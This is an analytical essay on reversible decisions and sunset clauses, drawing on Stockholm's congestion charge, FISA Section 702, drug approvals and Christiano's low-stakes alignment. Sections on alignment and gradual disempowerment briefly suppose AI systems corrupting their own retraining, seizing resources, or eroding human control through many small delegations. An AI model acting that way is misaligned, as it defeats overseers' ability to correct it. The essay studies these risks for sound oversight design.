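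Suppose the committee thinks the benefit rules are 70 per cent likely to be good and could never undo them. Accepting them now is worth 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 100 = 12. But another country is about to adopt the same rules, and in a year its results will show whether they work. If a year's delay reduces the gain by a tenth, waiting is worth 0.7 × 54, or 37.8, because the committee will then accept the rules only if they work. It should wait, although 0.7 is above its threshold of 0.625.

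If the committee could undo the rules at a loss of 5 and had a 90 per cent chance of noticing a failure, accepting now would be worth 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 14.5, or about 37.7, so waiting would have almost no advantage.

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for delay holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. Even where the case holds, delay helps only if somebody learns something in the meantime. If no other country tries the rules, the committee will know no more next year than it does now.

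Listokin (2008), in *Learning Through Policy Variation*, argues that policymakers should favour policies with uncertain results if those policies are reversible. In his example, an existing policy yields $50 a year indefinitely. A new one costs $20 to introduce and has a 20 per cent chance of yielding $120 a year and an 80 per cent chance of yielding nothing, so its average yield is only $24 a year.

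At a discount rate of 10 per cent, keeping the old policy is worth $500. Trying the new one for a year and going back if it fails is worth about $586. The trial is worthwhile because a failure costs one year's benefits plus the $20, while the benefits of a success continue indefinitely. But if recognising a failure takes four years, trying the new policy is worth slightly less than $500, so the policymaker should keep the old one.

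That example assumes that going back costs nothing, which Listokin admits is too strong. He thinks most policies are more reversible than people assume, since money already spent on a change does not prevent a later one. This is plausible for something like a default rule in contract law, which a court can change back, but less so for a benefit system that has laid off its caseworkers.

### Low-stakes decisions in AI alignment

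Researchers face a similar choice when an AI system recommends something they cannot evaluate. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano imagines an AI that designs a particle accelerator and defends the design with a physics argument nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse it and lose many things the AI could do.

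Approving a proposal and watching the results makes more sense if no single decision matters much. Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* defines a situation as *low-stakes* if people care only about a system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. The system may then make bad decisions for a while, but retraining will correct the system before the damage becomes serious.

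Christiano also gives a more formal version. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can matter, k the number of decisions made before the system can learn from a result, and T the total number of decisions. The aim is for the system's total shortfall, compared with a well-aligned system, to grow no faster than ρk√T. The average shortfall per decision then shrinks in proportion to ρk/√T. If ρk is 50, the average is 0.5 after 10,000 decisions and 0.05 after a million, ignoring a constant factor.

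The quantity ρk is roughly the damage a system can do before anyone corrects it. A single benefit claim matters little to the country, but if the system decides a million claims a year and a wrongful refusal takes a year to come to light, k is a million. Checking sooner reduces the possible damage, just as limiting the effect of each decision would.

This works only if AI systems cannot corrupt their own retraining or quickly seize resources, and if someone can tell how good each decision was. The mathematical guarantee covers only a simple class of learning problems, although Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks.

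Christiano warns that even if every change is small and slow, the world could still "deteriorate in a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand". Retraining cannot correct this harm if nobody recognises it.

### Stockholm switches its congestion charge off and on

Stockholm's congestion charge came close to the ideal case, because its effects appeared within days and the city could remove it overnight. The Green Party made a trial of the charge a condition of supporting a Social Democratic national government, although Stockholm's Social Democratic mayor had promised voters there would be no charge. Opponents called for a referendum, confident of winning it. Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion charges*, considers it crucial that the vote came after the trial.

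From 3 January to 31 July 2006, drivers paid €1 to €2 each time they crossed a line around Stockholm's inner city on a weekday, up to €6 a day. The city hoped to cut traffic across the line by 10 to 15 per cent. *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues, 2012) reports that traffic fell by 28 per cent in January compared with a year earlier, and by the spring had settled at about 21 per cent below the 2005 level.

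The charge ended on schedule, and traffic immediately rose, though it stayed 5 to 10 per cent below the 2005 level. In September, 53 per cent of the city's voters chose to keep the charge. A new Liberal-Conservative government brought it back in August 2007, and traffic that month was again 21 per cent below its level two years earlier.

Removing Stockholm's congestion charge made the evidence for its effect much stronger, even though the trial was not randomized. A fall in traffic in January 2006 might have had some other cause, such as higher fuel prices. It is hard to think of another cause that would have begun with the charge, mostly disappeared when the charge ended and returned with it a year later.

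Traffic did not fully return to its old level, so removing a policy does not always remove its effects. Börjesson and colleagues suggest that some drivers had found alternatives they preferred, while others had bought a motorcycle, for example, and had no reason to switch back. They also warn that roadworks and faulty equipment make the figures for the year without charges less reliable. The charge's return cut traffic by only about 12 to 17 per cent compared with that year.

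Voters could judge the charge without understanding any traffic model, because they had recently lived with and without it. Just before the trial, only 34 per cent expected to vote for a permanent charge, according to TransportXtra's *Introducing road user charging need not be political suicide*. Some may have changed their minds simply because they got used to paying.

Several neighbouring municipalities also held votes, and the combined result was a majority against the charge. Eliasson, whom TransportXtra calls the scheme's architect, objects that only municipalities where polls already showed opposition held those votes. More than two-thirds of the population and all the political parties eventually supported the charge.

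### Why reversal gets more expensive

Stockholm's charge would be harder to remove now than in 2006, partly because other plans depend on it. In the deal that brought it back, politicians set aside its revenue for a new bypass, part of a ten-year transport package worth about €10 billion. Abolishing the charge would have left a gap in that budget. *Long-Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* (2018) reports that Stockholm also raised the peak rate by 75 per cent in 2016 and extended the system to more traffic.

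People also make private plans around a policy. Stockholm at first exempted cars that could run on alternative fuels, and their share of cars rose from 3 per cent in 2006 to 15 per cent in 2009. The exemption ended for newly sold cars in 2009, but existing owners kept it until 2012. The benefit rules would also create beneficiaries, including claimants whom caseworkers would have refused. Reversing the rules would mean taking money from some of them.

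The old way of working also disappears. Suppose the ministry stops hiring caseworkers when the rules take effect, and 15 per cent of those remaining leave each year. After five years, 44 per cent are left, and after fifteen years only 9 per cent. If the rules do harm that takes fifteen years to appear, almost no caseworkers will remain by the time the committee learns it needs them.

Those who stay may also lose some of their skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres who examine the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres had introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, when they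 worked without it, they found one in 22.4 per cent.

Each doctor had done more than 2,000 of these examinations, and on average they had 27.6 years of experience. They also kept working unaided on some days, because the centres switched the tool on for some days and off for others. If the tool caused the decline, regular practice without the tool was not enough to prevent it.

The evidence for that is limited. The comparison covers only about three months before and three months after the tool was introduced. Patients in the two periods differed somewhat, although the decline remained after adjusting for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas doctors found per examination did not change.

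A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors before they had an AI tool, while they used it and after they lost it. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they had the tool and 27.2 per cent after they lost it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Pedersen and colleagues suggest the decline in Poland may be temporary, because doctors there were still using the tool on other days.

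The Norwegian result is only partly reassuring. The margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23 per cent. These doctors had found no more polyps with the tool than without it, so they may never have relied on it. A caseworker who approves a formula's decisions all day would probably rely on the formula much more. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) considers the evidence too weak to establish how large or lasting such losses are. Sánchez recommends directly measuring clinicians' performance with and without AI.

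### Many reversible steps can add up to an irreversible change

A society might give up control in the same way, through many changes that each seem easy to undo. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, raises this concern. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises such scenarios, describes this one as humans gradually losing influence over key social systems as AI systems become more capable than human experts in many connected fields. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that the decisions to delegate are local and often rational, and that their effects compound.

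In the benefit rules example, the ministry might first let the system decide claims because it is faster. Tribunals could then find fewer people who know how to judge a claim, and so use the system to review appeals. Universities might stop teaching the subject because nobody hires its graduates. Legislators would come to depend on the system's forecasts when they set the budget. Each decision could be sensible given the ones before it.

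The legislature would still have the legal power to repeal the rules. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that formal authority can outlast effective influence. It counts disempowerment as permanent only if people also lose every realistic means of regaining their influence, so a society that can still do so has not yet suffered the worst outcome.

This has not happened to any society. *Why do we need social singularity?* objects that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. An interruption might give people time to rebuild what they had lost. Even without that assumption, the narrower worry remains that a series of small changes can be much harder to undo than any one of them.

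Checking each step separately would not prevent this. Suppose the ministry makes twenty changes, one after another. Each costs 2 to undo, plus 0.5 for every later change that depends on it. When the committee checks a new change, nothing depends on it yet, so the committee correctly finds that undoing it would cost 2. If every later change depends on all the earlier ones, undoing all twenty would cost 20 × 2 + 190 × 0.5 = 135, more than the loss of 100 from keeping bad rules. The reversal cost would already have passed 100 at the seventeenth change.

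Harm can go unnoticed in the same way. Suppose the error rate starts at 10 per cent and each year's changes add 0.2 percentage points. To detect one year's increase reliably, doctors would have to re-examine about 363,000 claims decided under the new rules and as many decided under the previous ones. After ten years the rate would be 12 per cent, and doctors could compare the latest rules with the original ones using only about 3,900 claims per group, but somebody would still have to be using the original rules.

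*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) uses the term *reversibility threshold* for the point beyond which institutions cannot rebuild lost human capacity through their normal processes. Rebuilding would then take so much money for so long that institutions could not justify choosing it over their existing AI systems. Where that point lies for any real system is an open question. The paper also warns that formal channels for objecting can make people more willing to accept further delegation. A reversibility check on each step could have that effect if the reviewing committee approved every step.

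### Keeping the way back open

The committee can instead measure every change against a fixed starting point and limit the total distance from it. In the example of the twenty changes, it could require a new vote before the cost of returning to the original rules rose above 30. The ministry would reach that limit after eight changes. A limit on the share of claims that the system decides would be cruder but easier to check.

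*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) supports a limit of this kind with a mathematical model of one person and an AI adviser. As the adviser's influence grows, the person becomes less able to achieve their goals without it, and a cap set from outside limits that part of the loss. The model does not account for the adviser changing what the person wants. A committee that has come to share the system's idea of a good decision may see no reason to go back.

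The ministry could keep a working fallback by having caseworkers decide a randomly chosen 5 per cent of claims under the original rules. That would be 50,000 claims a year, easily enough for the comparison with the latest rules. The Polish study suggests giving this work to staff who do not also use the system.

Even a small group of caseworkers would make recovery much faster. If each experienced caseworker could train four others in a year, and those four could then train others, a group 5 per cent of the original size could return to full strength within two years. But if the new rules are good, some claimants will wait months longer than they need to.

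The ministry should also rehearse returning to the original rules. Once a year, a region chosen at random could switch back to them for a month at short notice. The ministry would record what the switch cost and how long claims took, and independent doctors would re-examine a sample of the decisions. A rehearsal could reveal that nobody can open the old files, or that the old forms require a medical report that hospitals no longer produce.

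Money to reverse the rules needs to be available before anyone wants to reverse them, because a ministry that has just spent its budget on new rules will struggle to pay for their removal. The committee could put the estimated reversal cost into a fund that neither the proposer nor the ministry controls, and add to it if rehearsals become more expensive. It could also require the proposer to pay any cost above their own estimate. A proposer who expects the reversal to be cheap will object less to this condition than one who knows it will be expensive.

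Without such conditions, a self-interested proposer has an incentive to exaggerate how easily the committee could reverse a decision. Suppose one proposal in ten is good and the proposer can design the test. With a threshold of 0.625, the proposer can get at most 16 per cent of its proposals accepted. If it persuades the committee that reversing a bad rule would mean a loss of 5 and that somebody will notice 90 per cent of failures, the threshold falls to 0.19 and the proposer can get about 51 per cent accepted. If bad rules then turn out to be irreversible, the committee loses an average of about 35 per proposal.

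The committee therefore has to test the claim "this can be undone" like any other. It should ask what exactly would return to its earlier state, since repealing the rules would not bring back the caseworkers. A rehearsal can test part of the claim, but its result also has to hold for a full reversal. A region rehearsing the reversal can borrow experienced staff from its neighbours for a month, which would be impossible if the whole country had to go back at once.

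## Sunset clauses

A committee that can reverse a decision may never get round to doing so. A sunset clause sets a date for reconsidering the decision. The committee could accept the benefit rules for five years, after which they would end unless it voted to renew them.

### The change of default

A committee that can only accept or refuse proposals has no power over a permanent measure after accepting it. Ending the benefit rules would take a repeal, which the committee can't write. If the rules expire after five years, the ministry has to propose renewing them, and the committee can end them by refusing. In general, a sunset clause requires a measure's supporters to win a renewal instead of requiring its opponents to win a repeal.

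This matters most when several bodies have to agree. Suppose a law needs the consent of two chambers and a president, and that after five years each of the three independently has a 70 per cent chance of opposing it if it is bad and a 30 per cent chance if it is good.

| | Chance that a bad law ends | Chance that a good law ends |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent law, all three must agree to repeal it | 34% | 3% |
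| Expiring law, all three must agree to renew it | 97% | 66% |

The three bodies judge equally well in both rows. The sunset only changes what happens when they disagree, so it prevents false acceptances but causes many false refusals. If keeping a good law gains 60 and keeping a bad one loses 100, the sunset is better when half of all laws are good, averaging 8.9 against −3.7 for the permanent law. When 70 per cent are good, the permanent law is better, averaging 21.2 against 13.6. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) also recommends temporary laws as the normal choice only in certain well-defined areas.

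### Why the second decision needs new evidence

Suppose the committee was 70 per cent sure of the benefit rules when it accepted them. If it learns nothing in five years, it will still be 70 per cent sure and will have no new reason to vote differently. Renewing the rules is worth 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 100 = 12. If the committee instead gets a result from the 80/20 test before the vote, a pass raises the probability to 0.90 and a failure lowers it to 0.37, below the acceptance threshold of 0.625. Renewing only after a pass is worth 0.56 × 60 − 0.06 × 100 = 27.6, more than twice as much. A ministry report would add nothing if the ministry would write a favourable one whether or not the rules were good.

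The prospect of such evidence can justify accepting rules that the committee would otherwise refuse. If the committee thinks the rules are only 50 per cent likely to be good, and permanent rules would last 25 years, accepting them permanently is worth −20. Accepting them for five years is worth a fifth of that, or −4, and the test then makes the other twenty years worth four-fifths of 14, or 11.2. The temporary version is therefore worth 7.2.

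But the committee has to be willing to let the rules lapse. If it will renew them with probability r whatever the test shows, the temporary version is worth 7.2(1 − r) − 20r, which is negative once r is above about 26 per cent. A self-interested proposer who expects automatic renewal will gladly offer a sunset clause, because the proposer loses nothing by including it and it may win the first vote.

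### Expiry tied to an evaluation

A plain sunset clause sets only an expiry date. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, also describe conditional sunsets, under which a law ends unless an evaluation finds that it worked. Lawmakers can write the clause so that a favourable finding renews the law automatically, or so that the legislature must still vote to renew it. Automatic renewal prevents a good law from lapsing because the legislature is deadlocked, but it gives most of the decision to renew to whoever certifies the result.

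The condition would be worth very little if the ministry that runs the benefit rules also certified that it had been met. Medicare's rule for expanding pilots gives that job to the actuary. *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets* (Manns, 2025) proposes giving it to inspectors general, the watchdogs inside American government agencies, starting with a pilot.

Texas ties expiry to a review but leaves the decision with legislators. Its Sunset Advisory Commission reviews state agencies in rotation. Each agency first evaluates itself, then the commission's staff separately analyze its performance, its costs and whether the state still needs it. After public hearings, the commission recommends keeping, changing or abolishing the agency. If the legislature does nothing, the agency ends automatically.

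According to the Knee Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026), the commission reviewed 13 bodies in 2024 and 2025, and legislators adopted three-quarters of its proposed changes to funding and statutes. The forecast saving is $135 million over five years, which doesn't count anything people lose when a service shrinks. Still, Texas legislators get an analysis that the agency under review didn't write, which an expiry date alone wouldn't give them.

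### How expiry dates affect votes

Underhill and Ayres tested whether a sunset clause makes people more willing to support a law. In 2019 they recruited 1,639 American adults online, and each read about one proposed law on either drug overdoses or Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. They randomly varied whether the law was liberal, conservative or neutral, and whether it was permanent, expired after five years unless Congress renewed it, or expired after five years unless the health department certified that it had worked.

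Neither kind of sunset clause changed support overall. Both raised support for conservative laws, mainly among liberals, but neither made conservatives more willing to support liberal laws. This political difference needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, because the sample had fewer conservatives and Underhill and Ayres did not correct for multiple comparisons. More troubling for a veto holder, people thought a law was more likely to work if it had a plain five-year limit, although anyone can put such a limit on a bad law. The limit tied to an evaluation did not have this effect.

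Underhill and Ayres also cite Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel's study of 1,025 bills introduced in Congress between 2007 and 2009. About 13 per cent of bills with a time limit became law, compared with 5 per cent of permanent ones. Bills with time limits probably differ from permanent ones in other ways too, so the limit may not explain the whole gap.

People also seem to judge a measure more kindly once it is in force. Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues (2020), in *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures*, asked 1,206 Jewish Israelis whether interrogators should be allowed to use physical force on Jewish citizens suspected of terrorism. Approval was 59.2 per cent when the policy was new and 74.8 per cent when it was already in force, although participants had been given no evidence that it worked. Whether the policy had been in force for six months or five years made little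 difference.

A policy that comes up for renewal is still in place because the committee voted for it the first time. If the committee takes the policy's survival as a sign that it is useful, it is counting its own earlier vote as evidence. Some respondents may have made the same assumption about policies that last, which isn't unreasonable.

In another of these experiments, 395 people could reject the policy, approve it permanently or choose one of three temporary periods. When one year was the shortest period offered, 32.5 per cent chose it, but only 12.6 per cent did when they could also choose six months. People apparently picked the shortest period, whatever its length. A proposer who wants a long first term can therefore leave out the shorter options.

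### Whether expiry dates remove bad laws

Legislatures do not always renew temporary laws. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, reports that most of the temporary laws in his study of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, expired. Temporary laws rose from 3.5 per cent of all legislation in the first Knesset to 15.4 per cent in the nineteenth.

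Expiry alone doesn't show that legislators removed the bad laws, because some temporary laws are meant for a temporary need and end when it does. Bar-Siman-Tov's findings also cast doubt on the idea that legislatures use temporary laws mainly to experiment and learn. Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit (2019), in *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation*, found that Israeli governments also used expiry dates to overcome opposition and avoid scrutiny. Government bills with sunset clauses passed significantly more often than government bills in general.

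The experience of American states is one test of whether sunset laws work. Colorado passed one of the first comprehensive sunset laws in 1976, and about three dozen states had some form of sunset review by the early 1980s. According to a survey that Underhill and Ayres cite, twelve of those states later dropped it. Their reasons included its cost, heavy lobbying, and how few agencies were closed.

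Newer research is far more favourable. In the data record for their *Journal of Regulatory Economics* article *An Iridescent Sunset*, Quandt and Jones (2026) estimate that sunset provisions raised a state's economic output per person by 59.8 per cent, or $14,000. Quandt's summary for the Archbridge Institute gives an increase of 27 per cent, or about $9,000, within ten years.

Both figures are hard to believe. A gain of 60 per cent would lift Mississippi, the poorest state, to about the national average. Quandt and Jones compared the change in output in states that adopted sunset laws with the change in states that had not. This method works only if the two groups would have grown alike without the laws. Most adopting states passed their laws within a few years of each other, so anything else that helped those states in that period would look like an effect of the laws. When Quandt and Jones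 left out states without a good match, the average effect became meaningfully smaller.

Their result for Tennessee is more plausible. They compared Tennessee with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before it changed its law in 1991, and found a gain of about $3,000 per person. The Cicero Institute's *New Research* attributes this to an unusually strict design, under which administrative rules expire within a year unless the legislature renews them. The institute campaigns on state policy and employs Quandt. Tennessee is also one success among four states with expiring rules.

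*Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review*, an earlier comparison of all fifty states, found that sunset provisions reduced the amount of regulation more than other review procedures did. That fits with rules expiring by default, but it does not show that the states removed the right rules, since a sunset that ended good and bad rules at random would also reduce the total.

Quandt also finds that the gains fade about five years after adoption. One explanation is that the first reviews eliminate the most obviously useless programmes. Another is that agencies learn how to survive a review, which would make later reviews less informative just as the committee came to rely on them.

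### Section 702 and the evidence Congress did not have

Since 2008, Congress has used expiry dates to keep control of a major surveillance power, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. These include their messages with Americans, which the FBI can then search without a warrant. Congress has set a new expiry date at each renewal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025).

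Supporters of renewal have sometimes avoided a separate vote on it. In December 2023 congressional leaders put a four-month extension into the $886 billion defence bill. According to Reason's *Congress Renews Warrantless Digital Spying Program* (2023), the Speaker of the House had promised votes on two competing bills, one with serious reforms, but those votes did not happen. Thirty-four senators supported removing the extension, but it stayed in, so members who opposed the surveillance had to vote against the whole military budget. The bill then passed the House by 310 to 118.

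In April 2024 Congress renewed Section 702 for two years. It then postponed the April 2026 deadline twice, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 for a renewal until 2029. The bill added reviews of FBI searches but also banned a central bank digital currency. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the Senate refused, by 52 votes to 47, to take up the bill on 5 June. The House then rejected another short extension by 218 to 198, and Section 702 lapsed on 12 June.

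A dispute over an appointment, rather than surveillance abuses, finally stopped the renewal. The Associated Press reports in *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) that Democrats withheld their votes because President Trump had picked Bill Pulte, who had no known national security experience, as acting director of national intelligence. The sunset clause gave them real bargaining power, but they used it to contest the appointment, not to judge how well the programme worked.

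The lapse did not stop the collection either. A transition clause keeps existing court authorizations in force until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). In March, a secret court had approved another year of collection, so the agencies can continue until 17 March 2027. Banner and Backbone reports that Jay Clayton, the new intelligence director, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the amount collected. Some lawmakers had feared that communications companies would stop handing over data while challenging their orders in court, according to McDaniel's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026).

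The transition clause made it easier for Congress to refuse renewal, which helped make the deadline real. But it also let the agencies go on collecting after 12 June, so Congress learned nothing about what the country would lose without Section 702. When Stockholm switched off its congestion charge, by contrast, everyone could see the traffic return.

Congress therefore had to rely largely on the agencies' own account. The government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under Section 702. Even if that is right, the figure does not show how much of the information the agencies could have obtained another way, or with a warrant for searches about Americans.

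Evidence about abuses was no easier to check. According to FBI figures quoted in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), the bureau's searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. But Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress in January 2026 that the FBI did not track all its searches, so the true number might be much higher.

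The court that approved the collection in March had found a problem of this kind. Its ruling is still secret, but IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* summarises press accounts of filters that let analysts narrow their results to one American's messages without the approvals and records the law requires. The court treated this as a search and ordered changes. Eight days after the ruling, a government fact sheet reported 98.9 per cent FBI compliance on searches about Americans and did not mention the court's findings.

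An audit of logged searches can find a high compliance rate even if the real rate is much lower. Suppose the FBI logged 7,413 searches and 98.9 per cent followed the rules, leaving about 82 that did not. If analysts also made 2,000 improper searches that nobody logged, the real compliance rate would be 78 per cent, but an audit of the log would still find 98.9 per cent. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* argues that unlogged searches escaped both the audits and the annual count.

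The ruling was the best independent evidence available, and the law required the government to release it, or a summary of its legal conclusions, by 13 September. Two senators complained in late October that the government had still published neither. Congress had set deadlines for its own decision and for the release of the evidence, but missing the second deadline had no automatic consequence, so the agencies could still ask for renewal.

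In November, intelligence officials wrote to Congress that delay would endanger lives, and supporters again considered using the defence bill to restore Section 702. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, points out that the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the programme, which gave supporters a reason to hurry. By early December, Congress had not restored Section 702 or settled whether the defence bill would include it or whether searches for Americans' data would need a warrant.

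### The expiry dates in the 2017 tax law

An expiry date can also make a proposal look cheaper than it is. In 2017 Republicans in Congress passed a large tax cut and set many of its provisions to expire, including 23 sections that lowered individual income taxes until the end of 2025. Underhill and Ayres report that the official forecast put the ten-year cost at $1.5 trillion, and that it would have been $2.2 trillion without the expiry dates. But critics said at the time that Congress would probably renew the cuts.

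To estimate the law's real cost, a legislator had to guess how likely renewal was. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* (2015) makes this argument about an earlier temporary cut in capital gains tax. If renewal was 80 per cent likely, the 2017 law's expected cost was $1.5 trillion + 0.8 × $0.7 trillion, or about $2.1 trillion. The official figure of $1.5 trillion was correct only if every cut ended on schedule.

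In July 2025 Congress made most of the temporary individual tax cuts permanent as part of a larger budget act. When the Senate first passed the cuts, it counted their expiry as a saving. In 2025 it measured the act against a forecast in which the cuts would have continued anyway, so extending them appeared to cost nothing. The Congressional Budget Office expected the act to add about $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years compared with existing law, under which the cuts would have expired.

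The ministry could use the same trick on the benefit committee by presenting only five years of costs for a scheme that everybody expected to last twenty-five. Before the first vote, the committee can ask for both the five-year and the twenty-five-year totals and decide which one it will use as the baseline at renewal.

### Provisional approval of drugs

Drug regulators in America and Europe both approve some medicines before the evidence is complete, but with opposite defaults. Under accelerated approval, which began in 1992, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious illness because it improves a surrogate measure, such as tumour size. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients benefit. The approval stays in force until somebody withdraws it.

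The European Union's conditional authorization, introduced in 2006, lasts one year. The company must apply each year to renew it and supply the missing evidence by agreed dates. The European Medicines Agency reviews the company's progress, and the European Commission makes the final decision.

Confirmatory trials in America have often been late. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general found that 104 of the 278 accelerated approvals granted by then had incomplete trials, and that 35 of those 104 had missed an original completion date. Medicare and Medicaid had spent more than $18 billion in four years on 18 drugs with overdue trials.

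Completed trials have also often failed to show that a drug helps patients. In a 2024 study in the medical journal JAMA, Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, only 20 had been shown to help patients live longer or better. The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 to regular approval, in some cases based on another surrogate measure. Ten had been withdrawn, and seven were still undecided.

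Withdrawal can take years if the company resists. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. In 2019, a trial with about 1,700 women found no benefit. FDA staff proposed withdrawal in October 2020, but the company asked for a hearing, and Makena stayed on sale until the FDA ended its approval in April 2023, four years after the failed trial.

Annual expiry doesn't always prevent this, even though European regulators only have to refuse a renewal. Translarna, a drug for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, kept its conditional authorization from 2014 to 2025, despite trials that missed their main goals in 2015 and 2022. The European Medicines Agency recommended against renewal in 2023, but the company appealed, and the Commission asked the agency to reconsider before finally refusing. Families with no good alternative were pleading for the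 drug, which would make a regulator hesitate.

Blenrep, a blood-cancer drug that both systems approved in August 2020, was withdrawn sooner under the American default. After a confirmatory trial failed in November 2022, the drug's maker, GSK, began withdrawing it in the United States that month at the FDA's request. The European authorization lasted until early 2024. GSK's cooperation mattered more than which side had to act. Later trials of Blenrep in combination with other drugs succeeded, and both systems approved it again in 2025, so a failed test of one use should not end research into others.

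Three drugs are too few to show which system works better overall. The European agency's review of the first ten years of conditional authorization gives better evidence of how often the expiry rule has an effect. By mid-2016 the agency had granted 30 conditional authorizations. Eleven had become standard authorizations, 17 were still conditional, and two companies had withdrawn their drugs for commercial reasons. Regulators had not revoked any. That may reflect careful selection at the start, but it gave companies little reason to fear the annual deadline.

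Congress reformed the American system in December 2022 without adding an expiry date. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, and companies must report progress about every six months. This deals with late trials directly, because patients have less reason to join a trial once they can get the drug outside it. Congress also replaced the old hearing with a shorter procedure. The FDA first used it against the cancer drug Pepaxto, and took seven months from proposal to decision, compared with 30 for Makena. Pepaxto was an easy first case, though, because its maker had already stopped selling it in America.

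### What makes expiry credible

A sunset clause is credible if the committee would let the measure end after a bad result. Suppose the benefit rules fail their test and the chance they are good falls to 0.2. Renewing them is then worth 0.2 × 60 − 0.8 × 100 = −68. If letting them lapse is worth less than −68, the committee should renew rules it believes are probably bad. A proposer can therefore defeat the clause by making people depend on the measure before it is due to end, or by tying renewal to a bill that nobody dares to reject.

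The committee can make a lapse less disruptive by ending the rules gradually. Awards already made could stay valid while new claims go back to caseworkers, much as existing court orders stayed in force after Section 702 lapsed. Unlike in the surveillance case, the committee would soon see what changes without the rules. It should also require a separate vote on renewal, so that rejecting the rules doesn't mean rejecting the budget.

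Late evidence should count against renewal. Suppose the ministry would be late with the results 20 per cent of the time if the rules were good and 60 per cent of the time if they were bad, because it has more reason to delay bad news. If the probability that the rules are good starts at 0.5, a missed deadline lowers it to 0.25. The committee could write into the clause that if the independent doctors' findings are not public three months before the vote, no renewal may last longer than six months, and the ministry may not move any more claims to the new rules in the meantime. A second missed deadline would end the rules. Without this limit, the ministry could get one short extension after another, each easier to grant than to refuse.

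The number of renewals matters too. If an AI system helped a ministry put 200 measures into force, each with a five-year limit, about 40 would come up for renewal every year. A committee with time to examine only 10 would vote on the other 30 much as it did the first time, by reading the proposer's case.

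## Predictions registered before the decision

When the benefit rules come up for renewal, the ministry will almost certainly be able to show that something improved. If it promised to cut the wait from five months to six weeks and only got it down to nine, it can still cite a large reduction. If wrong refusals rose, it may be able to cite a fall in wrong awards. A registered prediction settles beforehand what will count as success, because the proposer has to fix not only the forecast but also the date, the data source and what will happen if the forecast is wrong.

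### A prediction for the benefit rules

The committee can refuse any proposal that comes without a prediction, though it can't add one itself. To support its claim that the rules will reduce mistakes, the ministry might register the following.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measure | Share of decisions that two independent doctors would reverse after re-examining the claimant without knowing which rules were used |
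| Baseline | The same share among claims that caseworkers decide under the old rules in the same months, with a lottery assigning claims to the two groups |
| Forecast | 8 per cent under the new rules and 10 per cent under the old ones |
| Threshold | At least 1 percentage point lower under the new rules |
| Date | Decisions made in the second year after adoption; results public by 30 June of the third year, or the prediction counts as missed |
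| Data source | 4,000 claims from each group, which the national statistics office draws at random |
| Consequence of a miss | No more regions switch, and the rules end six months later unless the committee votes to keep them |

The threshold is easier to meet than the forecast because chance will move the result a little either way. If the rules cut the error rate from 10 to 8 per cent, the ministry will meet the threshold about 94 per cent of the time. If the rules change nothing, the ministry will still meet it about 7 per cent of the time.

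Each entry removes a way of redefining success later. Without a fixed baseline, the ministry could compare the new rules with an unusually bad year. Without a fixed date, it could answer every poor result by saying the rules need more time. If it could choose its own data, it might count only successful appeals, which leave out claimants too ill to appeal.

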